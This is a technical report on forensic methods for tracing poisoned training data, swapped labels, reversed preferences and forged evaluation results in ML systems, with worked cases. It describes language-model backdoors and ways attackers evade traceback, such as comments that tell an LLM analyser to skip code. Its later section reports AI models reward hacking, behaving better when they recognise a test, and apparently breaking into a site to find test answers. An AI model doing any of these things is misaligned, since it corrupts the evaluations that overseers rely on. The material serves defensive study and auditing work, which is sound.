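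Across all tests, precision ranged from 98.4% to 99.8% and recall from 96.8% to 99.9%. Tracing one failure in the largest dataset, which had 2.6 million pictures of faces, took three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The missed records did little harm. In the eyeglasses test, removing the missed photographs before training lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random.

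Spectral signatures came close on the simplest backdoor, with 95.3% precision and 92.4% recall, but reached only 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall on the malware. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse found no trigger for the malware or the eyeglasses. Unlike the method by Shan and colleagues, neither checks its results against a known failure.

### Attempts to defeat the method

Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and the training data. The attacker could move the poisoned records closer to clean ones, fill the gap between the two with harmless "helper" records, split the poison into two dissimilar groups, or use two triggers at once.

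Most of these tricks weakened the attack before they made it hard to trace. With 10,000 helper records in the face dataset, the attack's success fell from 99.8% to 21%, while precision fell only from 99.8% to 94.1%. With 15,000, the attack stopped working. According to the paper's overview, no countermeasure lowered precision or recall by as much as 4%, but precision fell by 5.7 percentage points here. That is still a good result for the investigator, and it suggests that an attacker has to choose between poison that works well and poison that is hard to trace.

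The method can also recognise some failures that poisoning didn't cause. If forgetting either group makes the wrong answer less likely, the program stops after the first round and reports no poisoning. It did this correctly in tests on ordinary mistakes and on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a clean model, with 100 examples of each kind per task.

### Harmful and false answers from language models

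A language model has billions of parameters, so its gradients take up a lot of storage. They are also misleading, because short answers produce larger gradients than long ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces gradients with a much shorter description of each record. The first half is the model's internal state just after it processes the prompt. The second half is the change to that state that would make the first word of the recorded answer more likely. The method describes the failure in the same way and ranks all records by how closely their descriptions match that of the failure.

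The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples, of which 250 were poisoned. In one test the poisoned examples had harmful answers, and in another the word "TY" at the start of a prompt changed the tone of the answer. In a third, smaller test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a factual error, such as giving sodium's symbol for silver.

| Poison | Share of the top-ranked records that were poisoned | Best of six earlier methods |
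|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (top 250) | 97–99% | 24–29% |
| "TY" backdoor (top 250) | 99.7–99.9% | 5–8% |
| Factual errors (top 100) | 88–98% | 34–53% |

For the backdoor, the earlier methods did little better than chance, since about 5% of 250 randomly chosen records would be poisoned. The new method took about 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model and about five hours on a 70-billion-parameter one. Influence functions took 20 hours on the smaller model. The new method can also mark the words that mattered most in a record, and in the silver test it correctly marked the wrong symbol.

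However, the method measures how much a record resembles the failure without testing whether the failure would disappear if the record were removed. The backdoor test was also easy for an investigator who has the failed input, because that input and every poisoned prompt begin with "TY". A plain text search would have found all 250 poisoned records, but none of the six earlier methods was a text search. The test on factual errors is more convincing because its questions differed in wording. An investigator also wouldn't know where to stop in the ranking because, unlike Li and colleagues, they wouldn't know how many records were poisoned.

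### Insecure code from a programming assistant

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) deals with programming assistants that suggest insecure code when a trigger appears. Its program, CodeTracer, needs only the fine-tuning files and one reported failure, consisting of the programmer's unfinished code and the model's insecure continuation. It uses no gradients and doesn't run the faulty model.

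CodeTracer first uses a separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to describe what makes the suggested code dangerous and how an attacker might disguise it. It then divides the training files into functions, compares each function with the dangerous code, and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. Finally, the language model checks each of these files for the same dangerous behaviour. The comparison is meant to recognise code that does the same thing even if an attacker has renamed a few variables, which a search for identical text would miss.

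In most tests, 20 of 80,020 files (0.025%) were planted, a much smaller share than in the experiments with language models described above. Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. *Poison Forensics*, adapted to the same task, missed between 17% and 89%, because the attackers had made their files look like ordinary code and the files did not form a separate group. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had found and retrained the model, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, down from between 17% and 89%. Tracing one failure took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

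The paper rounds the false-positive rate to 0.00. Where 20 files were planted, CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, so most of the files on its list were false positives. An engineer could read such a list in an afternoon. Many of the clean files probably contain the same insecure coding pattern, written by programmers who didn't realize it was insecure.

The researchers also tried to mislead CodeTracer in two separate tests. When they padded dangerous functions with irrelevant code, CodeTracer missed 5% of the planted files. They then added comments telling the language model not to analyse the code nearby, and CodeTracer missed 2%. These results are encouraging, but the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, and outsiders may devise stronger attacks.

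### Training spread over many clients

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of a shared model on their own records and send only the resulting model changes to a central server. The server's operator may be able to trace a failure to a client, but it can't trace the failure to a particular record because it never sees the records.

FLForensics starts from an input that the shared model got wrong and traces the error back to malicious clients. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, call it the first method of its kind. They prove that it is secure under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it accurately identified the malicious clients on several standard datasets, even when the attackers tried to evade it. The method covers only targeted attacks, in which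 the attacker wants particular inputs misclassified, and not attempts to make the whole model worse. The researchers also leave open what happens if an attacker constructs the misclassified input that starts the investigation.

Gao, Quan and colleagues note that tracing in federated learning typically depends on gradient information saved during training. If 1,000 clients each send updates to 10 million parameters in each of 1,000 rounds, at four bytes per parameter, the complete record takes up 40 terabytes. An operator who keeps only the final model can't recreate those updates months later unless the clients still have their data and agree to train again.

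### When no single record looks harmful

The methods for language models and code both rely on the failure resembling the records that caused it, but sometimes it doesn't. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also make it give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A search for records similar to the bad advice would find nothing, because the fine-tuning data contain only code.

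*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients connect insecure code examples to a model's harmful answers. The study took 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and scored each by how well its gradient agreed with the gradients of the harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a model from the Mistral family, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The connection is real, but in the Qwen model it is too weak to reveal much about any single record.

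The researchers also made the calculation much cheaper by using only the last four of the model's processing blocks and storing a short summary of each gradient. They could then score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They compared the examples with 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, removed the 20% that agreed best and trained three small models on the rest. One automated jailbreak attack then succeeded less often:

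| Model | Full dataset | After removing 20% by gradient | After removing 20% by a language model's safety ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo | 48% | 41% | 46% |

Removing examples that a language model judged unsafe hardly helped, which suggests the examples responsible didn't look unsafe. But the method discarded almost 188,000 examples to get this result. A developer cleaning a dataset may accept that, but an investigator who wants to know who caused a failure needs a much shorter list.

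### From thousands of records to 100 million

In most of these experiments, poison was far more common than it is in case B.

| Experiment | Poisoned records | Share | Compared with case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, wrong-label backdoors | 1 in 10 | 10% | 40,000 times |
| Li and colleagues, "TY" backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 5% | 20,000 times |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, handwritten zeros | 150 of 10,150 | 1.5% | 5,900 times |
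| CodeTracer, main tests | 20 of 80,020 | 0.025% | 100 times |
| CodeTracer, largest test | 20 of about 8 million | 0.00025% | Equal |
| Case B | 250 of 100 million | 0.00025% | |

In CodeTracer's largest test, poisoned files made up the same share of the data as in case B, and CodeTracer missed no more than 2% of them. This is the best evidence here that an investigator can find very rare poison. But the files were fine-tuning data for a programming assistant, and each planted file contained some form of the dangerous code that later appeared in the failure. The false-positive rate is again given as 0.00, which with rounding could mean that up to 40,000 clean files out of eight million were wrongly flagged, although a shortlist of 500 would keep the number below that.

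The method of Shan and colleagues would be hard to apply to a large language model's initial training. If each round cleared half the remaining documents, getting from 100 million to 250 would take about 19 rounds. In every round, a copy of the model would have to forget one group of documents while training on all the others. Because such models make so few passes over their data, each round could take about as much computation as the original training. The test itself might also fail. A model that forgot half its training documents would probably answer almost everything differently, so the program might clear neither half and wrongly report that there was no poison.

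Computing time is less of an obstacle for the gradient method of Reddy and colleagues. At the speed they report, scoring 100 million documents would take about four and a half days, if web pages aren't longer than their examples. The method's weak point is its ranking. If the better of their two results held for case B, an average planted document would rank below about 13.5 million clean ones. They did their scoring for Tulu 3 with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, but they also found that gradients from one model don't always fit the answers of another. An investigator who has lost the original model therefore can't assume that a substitute will work.

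According to Reddy and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues (2026) traced internal features linked to emergent misalignment back to documents in the initial training data. Text laid out as instructions and responses, or worded the way a model writes, appeared to matter most. Explaining a broad tendency like this is a different task from finding 250 particular documents. A fair test would need a model whose initial training data contained known poison, such as those that Hu and colleagues trained with a file path as the trigger. Those researchers know which documents they planted, so they could measure precision and recall directly.

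Such tests are increasingly needed. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as datasets grow. If so, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of 100 million would need about the same 250 in a dataset of a billion.

For case B, the investigator should try a text search before any of this. A 500-word input contains 498 three-word sequences, and a search index can count how often each occurs in the training data. Common sequences will occur in thousands of unrelated documents. A sequence that occurs in about 250 documents, most of which also mention the unwanted behaviour, is a very strong lead. The search fails if the trigger is a topic or situation without fixed wording, in which case the investigator needs a method that compares meaning or gradients.

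### Influence without intent

A record can strongly influence a failure even if nobody meant any harm. Reddy and colleagues state that no adversary wrote the insecure code examples or the parts of Tulu 3 that weakened the models' safety. The examples their method tended to remove included maths solutions with Python error messages and arithmetic problems told as stories, though the researchers don't claim that these features cause the damage. If an outsider had contributed a thousand such maths solutions, a traceback program might rank them highly, and an investigator who treated influence as proof of guilt would accuse an innocent person.

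Honest mistakes can also form a group. If one annotator misunderstood the instructions and labelled every sarcastic threat "harmless", the model would learn that rule, and Shan and colleagues' method might well trace a failure to those labels. That would correctly identify the cause of the failure, but the labels alone wouldn't show why the annotator chose them.

An attacker could use traceback to frame someone. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully constructed failure might lead their program to an innocent data supplier, though the attacker would probably need access to the training data. Framing someone could be easier with CodeTracer, which relies on users to report failures honestly and never checks whether the model produced the reported code. A dishonest user could invent a report containing an insecure function known to be in a rival's files, and CodeTracer would flag those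 files.

The investigator can guard against invented reports by giving the reported input to the stored model. This takes repeated attempts, because a backdoor may work only some of the time. The weakest attack in the CodeTracer tests succeeded in 17% of attempts, so an investigator would need about 16 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Even a very precise method flags some clean records. In Shan and colleagues' test on 50,000 small pictures, about 5,000 were poisoned, and at 99.5% precision the program also flagged roughly 25 clean ones. If provenance records show that one supplier delivered nearly all the flagged pictures and 20 others delivered one or two each, the investigator has good reason to question the first supplier and little reason to question the rest. The investigator can't make this comparison without provenance records. Shan and colleagues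 want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

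## Altered labels, test sets and evaluation results

Tracing starts from a failure, but the 400 swapped labels in case A may never cause one that a user reports. If the earlier copies and the annotators' submissions are gone too, the investigator has to search the dataset for labels that don't fit their messages. The usual tool for this was designed to find honest mistakes, which limits its use against an insider.

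### Confident learning, step by step

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compare each label with the prediction of a model that never saw that label:

1. Split the dataset into parts, train a model on all but one part, and let it predict the labels of the part left out. Repeat until every record has a prediction.
2. For each class, take the records with that label and average the probability the model gives the class. This average is the class's threshold.
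3. For each record, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the record's likely label.
4. Count how often the given and likely labels differ, and use the counts to estimate the total number of errors. Flag that many records, starting with those where the given label looks worst beside the best alternative.

Here are eight messages from a dataset like the one in case A:

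| Message | Given label | Probability of "harmful" | Probability of "harmless" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.95 | 0.05 | harmful |
| 2 | harmful | 0.90 | 0.10 | harmful |
| 3 | harmful | 0.85 | 0.15 | harmful |
| 4 | harmful | 0.10 | 0.90 | **harmless** |
| 5 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | harmless |
| 6 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.90 | harmless |
| 7 | harmless | 0.45 | 0.55 | none |
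| 8 | harmless | 0.80 | 0.20 | **harmful** |

The threshold for "harmful" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, or 0.70. For "harmless" it is 0.65. Messages 4 and 8 reach the threshold of the opposite class, so they are probably mislabelled. Message 7 reaches neither threshold, so it isn't counted as correctly labelled or mislabelled. Each class has its own threshold because a model is often more confident about one class than another, and a single cut-off would then flag too many records in one class and too few in the other.

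### Wrong labels in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran this method on ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. They then showed the flagged records, or a random sample of them for the two largest sets, to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five workers reviewed each record, and a label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as wrong.

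| Test set | Records | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The highest rate was about 10%, in a collection of 50 million sketches, and the average over all ten sets was 3.3%. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the records that the program hadn't flagged. When experts later examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, they judged 16% of the labels wrong, which would put ImageNet's true error rate near 20% and mean that the program had missed more errors than it found. However, most of those photographs showed two things that each had their own class, and only 3.2%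 had one clearly better label.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large model, came first when scored against the wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the annotators' habitual mistakes, which raised their scores against the wrong labels.

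The same thing could happen in case A. If the developer sets aside a random tenth of the dataset as a test set after month 1, about 40 of the swapped labels end up in it. A model that has learned the swaps is then scored as correct when it repeats them.

### Why deliberate flips can escape

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the record's true class. In ImageNet, for example, an annotator is more likely to call a leopard a jaguar than a bathtub, regardless of the photograph. Random swaps in case A would fit this assumption, and the program would probably flag many of the clear ones. The assumption fails if an insider chooses which messages to relabel based on their content.

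Suppose 1,000 messages mention a particular group, 220 of those messages are threats, and the insider relabels 200 of the threats as harmless. In any large part of the dataset, about ten threats against this group will be marked "harmless" for every one marked "harmful", so a model trained on that part will probably learn that such threats are harmless. Its predictions will then agree with the insider's labels, and nothing will be flagged.

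Honest mistakes would also outnumber the swaps among flagged labels, as they do in a random sample. At an error rate of 1%, only one in 27 labels flagged by a perfect search would be the insider's work. Real searches are less accurate. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the label errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 don't match well with those people recognise.

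### Relabelling without seeing the old label

In blind relabelling, independent people label the messages again without seeing the old labels or knowing which messages are suspect. The Mechanical Turk workers weren't fully blind, because they saw the given label and the program's suggestion as options. Experts who reviewed the same photographs chose "neither" 10.6% of the time, against 6.4% for the workers, perhaps because the experts knew a better name than either option.

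If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. That is still too low for a search of the whole dataset, because the majority would wrongly dispute about 29,000 correct labels in case A. The search would also take nearly 4,400 hours at five seconds per judgement, the average for the Mechanical Turk workers.

Sampling by subject works much better. Reviewers who relabel 50 of the 1,000 messages about the targeted group would dispute about 11 of them, compared with one or two in 50 messages about anything else. Concentrating the swaps in one subject hid them from confident learning, but reviewers can detect them because they learned what a threat is somewhere other than this dataset. The method fails if nobody thinks to sample that subject, or if the reviewers share a blind spot, such as not understanding the slang in which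 the threats are written.

### Tampering with human preferences

Language-model developers also collect preference data by asking people to pick the better of two answers to the same question. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during later training. If somebody reverses enough choices in the same direction, the reward model may, for example, give higher scores to answers that recommend a certain company. The goblin habit at OpenAI involved no tampering, but it showed how far the effects of a slightly skewed reward can spread.

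Reversed preferences are harder to find than swapped labels because honest people often disagree about which answer is better. Suppose two honest raters agree on 75% of pairs. A new rater will contradict 25% of the untouched choices and 75% of the reversed ones, so each contradiction triples the odds that a choice was reversed. If 400 of 1,048,576 choices are reversed, the odds for any one of them start at 1 to 2,620. Five new raters who all contradict a choice multiply those odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the chance that it was reversed to only about one in 12. This assumes that the five raters judge independently, which they don't if they are all unsure about the pair for the same reason.

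An investigator therefore learns more by checking whom the disputed choices favour. If the disagreement is honest, they should favour the company about as often as they hurt it. If nearly all of them favour the company and come from one rater or one week, they are much harder to explain as honest disagreement.

Hashes also work for preference data if each one covers the question, both answers, their order and the recorded choice. If a hash covered only the choice, an insider could reverse the preference undetected by swapping the two answers and leaving "left answer is better" unchanged.

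### Six parts of an evaluation record

Test results can go wrong in more places than a label can, and each place needs its own check.

| Part | Possible tampering | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Replace hard questions with easy ones | Publish a hash of all items before testing |
| Reference answers | Change an answer to match the model's | Include the answers in that hash, and let experts solve a sample unseen |
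| Grader | Loosen the grading instructions | Freeze and hash the grading program, its model version and its instructions |
| Transcripts | Edit or replace what the model wrote | Log a hash of each transcript when the run ends |
| Grades and scores | Overwrite a fail with a pass | Grade the stored transcripts again and recalculate the score |
| Choice of runs | Leave out bad runs, or repeat them until they pass | Match the runs launched against the runs reported |

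The published hashes must be out of reach of anyone who can edit the results, for instance in a log with outside witnesses.

Even honest testers don't always use the same items. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, reports results on its *SWE-bench Verified* page for 484 of that programming test's 500 problems, the ones it could validate on its own computers. A score on 484 problems isn't directly comparable with one on 500, and comparing hashes of the item lists reveals the difference.

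The choice of test items can change a result more than many kinds of tampering. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Either set would have been a reasonable choice, so a tester who chose after seeing both results could make the model look much better. Publishing the item list and the formula beforehand prevents this.

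Matching the runs launched against the runs reported takes some patience, because even honest testers abandon runs and change scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, six for each task, with restarts when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. People also review suspicious runs and sometimes change their scores. Unless someone logged the reason for each abandoned run and changed score at the time, an investigator nine months later can't tell whether the cause was a technical failure or an embarrassing result.

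### Case C, check by check

The developer in case C ran 600 safety tests, and somebody overwrote 12 of the 18 failures with passes. The hashes of the test items, reference answers and grader still match, because none of these changed. The number of runs also matches, with 600 launched and 600 reported.

Grading the 600 transcripts again reveals the change if only the grades were overwritten. The frozen grader returns 18 failures, 12 of which are recorded as "pass". A language-model grader may not give the same verdict twice. If its verdict changed on 1% of transcripts, there would be about six more mismatches, but 12 or more recorded passes turning into failures, with very few changes the other way, would still stand out. Using a newer version of the grader could spoil the comparison, since two grading models can disagree on far more than 12 transcripts in 600.

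A more careful forger also replaces the transcripts, so the grader passes all 12. Transcript hashes logged as each run ended would expose the replacement. The launch log might too, because the forger probably had to rerun those tests to get 12 genuine passing transcripts, and the log would then list at least 612 runs instead of 600.

If none of these records exist, the last resort is an independent rerun. If the true failure rate is 3%, 600 new runs would produce about 18 failures on average, but they could easily produce 12, which wouldn't strongly contradict the reported six. A rerun of 6,000 tests would give an estimate close to 3%, and at that rate, 600 honestly reported runs would have had only about a one-in-1,000 chance of showing six failures or fewer. The rerun is only useful if the developer kept the exact model and test settings from month 1. Otherwise, a real difference between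 two versions could be mistaken for forgery.

The calculation that turns grades into a score deserves as much suspicion as the grades themselves. In case C, changing failures to passes lowers the failure rate, but the same change can make a more complicated score worse. When METR experimentally replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. An investigator who only looks for suspiciously good scores could miss an edit like this.

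### Three corrections that took a year or more

Nobody has published a figure for how long a forged test result on a major AI model went undetected. The nearest comparison is with honest errors, which led to three large corrections in 2026.

| | First published | Corrected or withdrawn | Lag | Size of the fault | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 23 February 2026 | 18 months | At least 82 of 500 problems | OpenAI, which had made this version |
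| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 12 June 2026 | 19 months | 147 of 350 problems | Epoch AI, which runs the test |
| METR's time horizons | March 2025 | 3 March 2026 | Up to 12 months | Up to 20% off recent models' horizons | METR, which doesn't name the person |

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair real faults in open-source programs and runs tests on the result. In 2024, three experts checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reviewed the benchmark again after the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't reliably solved, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such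 as a particular function name, and so rejected correct repairs. Because OpenAI reviewed only problems that a model struggled with, it would have missed most flaws that let wrong answers pass.

The other clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned release notes describing the exact change the hidden test required. The model had seen the answer during training. An investigator could plant similar problems with reference answers that nobody could work out from the question, so that a model that gets them right has had access to the answers.

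OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, after scores on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. At its launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the figure at 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Some of the problems were added after the launch, so any errors in them went undetected for less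 time. The first reviewers were also experts, and they could probably judge whether a solution looked right but seldom had the days needed to solve the problem afresh. This is a good argument for checking reference answers blind.

METR's fault was in the formula and not in the test. For each model, METR fits a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The program should have chosen the h and β that fit the results best. Instead it maximised

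10 × (measure of fit) − β²

and the extra term penalised steep curves. The curves came out too flat, which made the strongest models look better than they were and the weakest look worse. METR now multiplies the fit by 100,000, so the penalty has practically no effect.

METR publishes its analysis code and run data, so any outsider could have found this. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted a new statistical model to the data and discussed several of METR's choices, but not the penalty. Rerunning METR's code wouldn't have helped, since it would have produced the same numbers. The surest check would have been to reimplement the formula from its description and compare the results.

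All three lags are longer than the nine months in case C, although thousands of people relied on these tests and nobody was hiding anything. Far fewer people would be able to notice if a forger edited 12 results in a private safety test.

### When the model being tested interferes

AI systems can also corrupt their own results. In a reward hack, a model gets the points without doing the task as intended. METR checks every set of runs for reward hacks, first with programs and keyword searches and then by hand, and several people then decide whether to change a run's score. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for the answers to a test.

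Altering a stored result afterwards is a further step. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its researchers have begun to study how well AI systems can tamper with evaluations, but it reports no confirmed case. It also says that models usually recognise a test and behave better during it. This distorts the result as surely as case C does, even though every hash, transcript and grade is genuine.

METR also gave agents a secret task alongside an ordinary one and measured how well a second model, the monitor, could detect the secret task from the agents' actions. The results depended on how capable the monitor was compared with the agent, so a monitor that works now may fail against a later, more capable model. An easier precaution is to keep the grader and the results on a computer that the tested model can't access.

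### What verifiable tests cost

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a test of 68 math problems whose solutions must be written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program checks every step, so anyone with the submitted proof can repeat the grading and get the same result. The problem statements can still be wrong, however. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18. Epoch AI warns that errors may remain, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem would still earn full marks. Few other subjects can use this method, because no program can verify that an answer about a rash or a contract is right.

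In other cases, people have to do the checking. The audit of SWE-bench Verified took more than 800 reviews for 138 problems. OpenAI also recommends tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, an approach it calls resource-intensive. To rerun METR's tasks, an outsider would need access to the private ones and, judging by METR's own pace, at least one to two weeks.

Models can learn the answers to public test items, but keeping the items private means few people can find the errors. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. OpenAI, which paid for much of the test, owns 300 of the questions, and Epoch AI withheld 50 randomly chosen solutions so that it could test OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions the company hadn't seen. A developer could do something similar in a safety test by leaving a random subset of the items and grades with an outside organisation.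 If the developer's own results later look much better than the outside organisation's, somebody should read the transcripts.

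## Dating the change, finding the affected models and removing the effect

Once an investigator has confirmed that somebody swapped 400 labels in case A, the next step is to date the change. The date narrows down who could have made it and separates the models trained on the wrong labels from those trained earlier.

### Nine lookups in 270 snapshots

Suppose the developer saved a snapshot every day from the start of month 1, about 270 in all. One of the swapped messages is a death threat that was labeled "harmful" before month 1 and is labeled "harmless" now. The investigator checks its label in the middle snapshot, which rules out half the possible dates, and then keeps halving what remains. This method, called bisection, needs at most nine lookups here, because nine halvings can search up to 512 snapshots. Programmers use it to find the edit that broke a program, and Git has a built-in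 command for it.

If the insider swapped the label on day 19, the search goes like this:

| Lookup | Snapshot | Label found | First altered snapshot is among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | harmless | 1–135 |
| 2 | 68 | harmless | 1–68 |
| 3 | 34 | harmless | 1–34 |
| 4 | 17 | harmful | 18–34 |
| 5 | 26 | harmless | 18–26 |
| 6 | 22 | harmless | 18–22 |
| 7 | 20 | harmless | 18–20 |
| 8 | 19 | harmless | 18–19 |
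| 9 | 18 | harmful | 19 |

This dates only one label, and the insider may have swapped others on other days. Dating all 400 separately takes at most 3,600 lookups. If the developer also kept a list of record hashes for every day, a program could compare all 270 lists, which take up about 9 gigabytes. Bisection is worthwhile when each lookup is slow. If restoring an archived snapshot takes four hours, restoring nine takes a day and a half, and restoring all 270 takes 45 days.

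### Reversed changes and unreliable snapshots

Bisection assumes that the labels stayed wrong once changed. Suppose the insider swapped the labels on day 19, restored them on day 60 and swapped them again on day 200. Snapshot 135 is clean, so the search moves to the later half and ends at day 200, missing the first swap. If the insider had instead restored the labels for good on day 60, the latest snapshot would be clean too, and the search would have no altered version to start from. In both cases, a model trained on day 45 would have learned the wrong labels.

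The investigator should first check the snapshot that each training run read. Checking every seventh snapshot, 38 in all, will also catch any alteration that lasted at least a week. To rule out shorter alterations, the investigator has to check every snapshot, and even that misses a change made and reversed on the same day.

Git's bisect command has a "skip" option for untestable versions, and an investigator can likewise skip a missing snapshot and test a neighbouring one, but the answer is then less exact. If snapshots 15 to 21 are gone, the search can show only that the label changed between days 14 and 22, so a model trained on day 18 has to count as possibly affected.

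An insider who can edit the snapshots can mislead the search. They could put the wrong labels into older snapshots, which would make the swap seem to predate their employment, or put correct labels into snapshots 19 to 80, which would direct suspicion at whoever had access on day 81. Before relying on a snapshot, the investigator should compare its hash with one stored where the insider couldn't reach it, and treat any snapshot whose hash doesn't match as missing.

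### Restoring the last known good version

*Data Integrity* (McBride, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how to find and restore the last good version of damaged data. In its laboratory set-up, one program hashes files and records when each file changed, which user changed it and with which program. Administrators choose the right backup using a central log that combines these records with those from other systems. Some backups are on write-once disks, which nobody can alter once they are locked.

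In one of their scenarios, which is close to case A, an insider with legitimate access changes entries in a database. The log contains every command sent to the database, so administrators can find the harmful ones and roll the database back to its state before they ran.

McBride and colleagues warn that restoring a whole backup may lose all the data added since. In case A, going back to snapshot 18 would undo more than eight months of honest corrections. The investigator should instead copy only the 400 original labels into the current dataset and log each one as a correction.

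The guide assumes that somebody has already detected the damage. According to WaterISAC's *New NIST Guides Securing Data Integrity Against Ransomware Attacks*, the companion guide SP 1800-25 covers identifying and protecting important data, and a second companion, SP 1800-26, covers detecting and responding to attacks. In case B, there is no good version to restore, so the developer has to delete the planted documents from every version it plans to reuse.

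### Following the records forward

Models that learned from the wrong labels need repairing too. To find them, the investigator starts a list with snapshots 19 to 270, adds everything made directly from an item on the list, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. Here is a small example:

| Item | Made from | Added in round |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Snapshot 12 | Never |
| Model 2 | Snapshot 45 | 1 |
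| Test set T | A tenth of snapshot 45 | 1 |
| Model 3 | Model 2, fine-tuned for a customer | 2 |
| Dataset S | New messages labelled by model 2 | 2 |
| Model 5's test score | Test set T | 2 |
| Model 4 | Dataset S | 3 |

Model 4 was not trained on any of the 400 messages, so searching its training data for them would find nothing. It may still have learned the insider's rule from the labels that model 2 gave to other messages, as the goblin habit spread at OpenAI through the models' own outputs. Model 5 was trained on different data, so only its score is in doubt.

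Some items on the list may be unharmed, so the investigator has to test each one. The search also depends on precise records. If the developer noted only that model 1 was trained on "the messages dataset", without the snapshot's number, nobody can rule out that it was trained on the altered data. For large models, it also helps to know when during training the model read a given record. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, urge developers to keep an index of this.

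In case C, no model was trained on the edited results, so the investigator has to find every document and decision that relied on the false 1% failure rate, starting with the decision to release the model.

### Testing the cause by retraining

Suppose model 2 was trained on the swapped labels and also misjudges threats against one group of people. To confirm that the labels are the cause, the developer can retrain the model with the correct ones and see whether the failure disappears.

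Two training runs can differ by chance, so the developer should train several models on the swapped labels and several on the correct ones. If five models trained on the swapped labels all fail and five trained on the correct ones all succeed, the labels are almost certainly responsible. If the labels made no difference, five failures and five successes would divide this way by chance only once in 252 times. This test is practical in case A, where each run takes one hour and all ten take ten hours.

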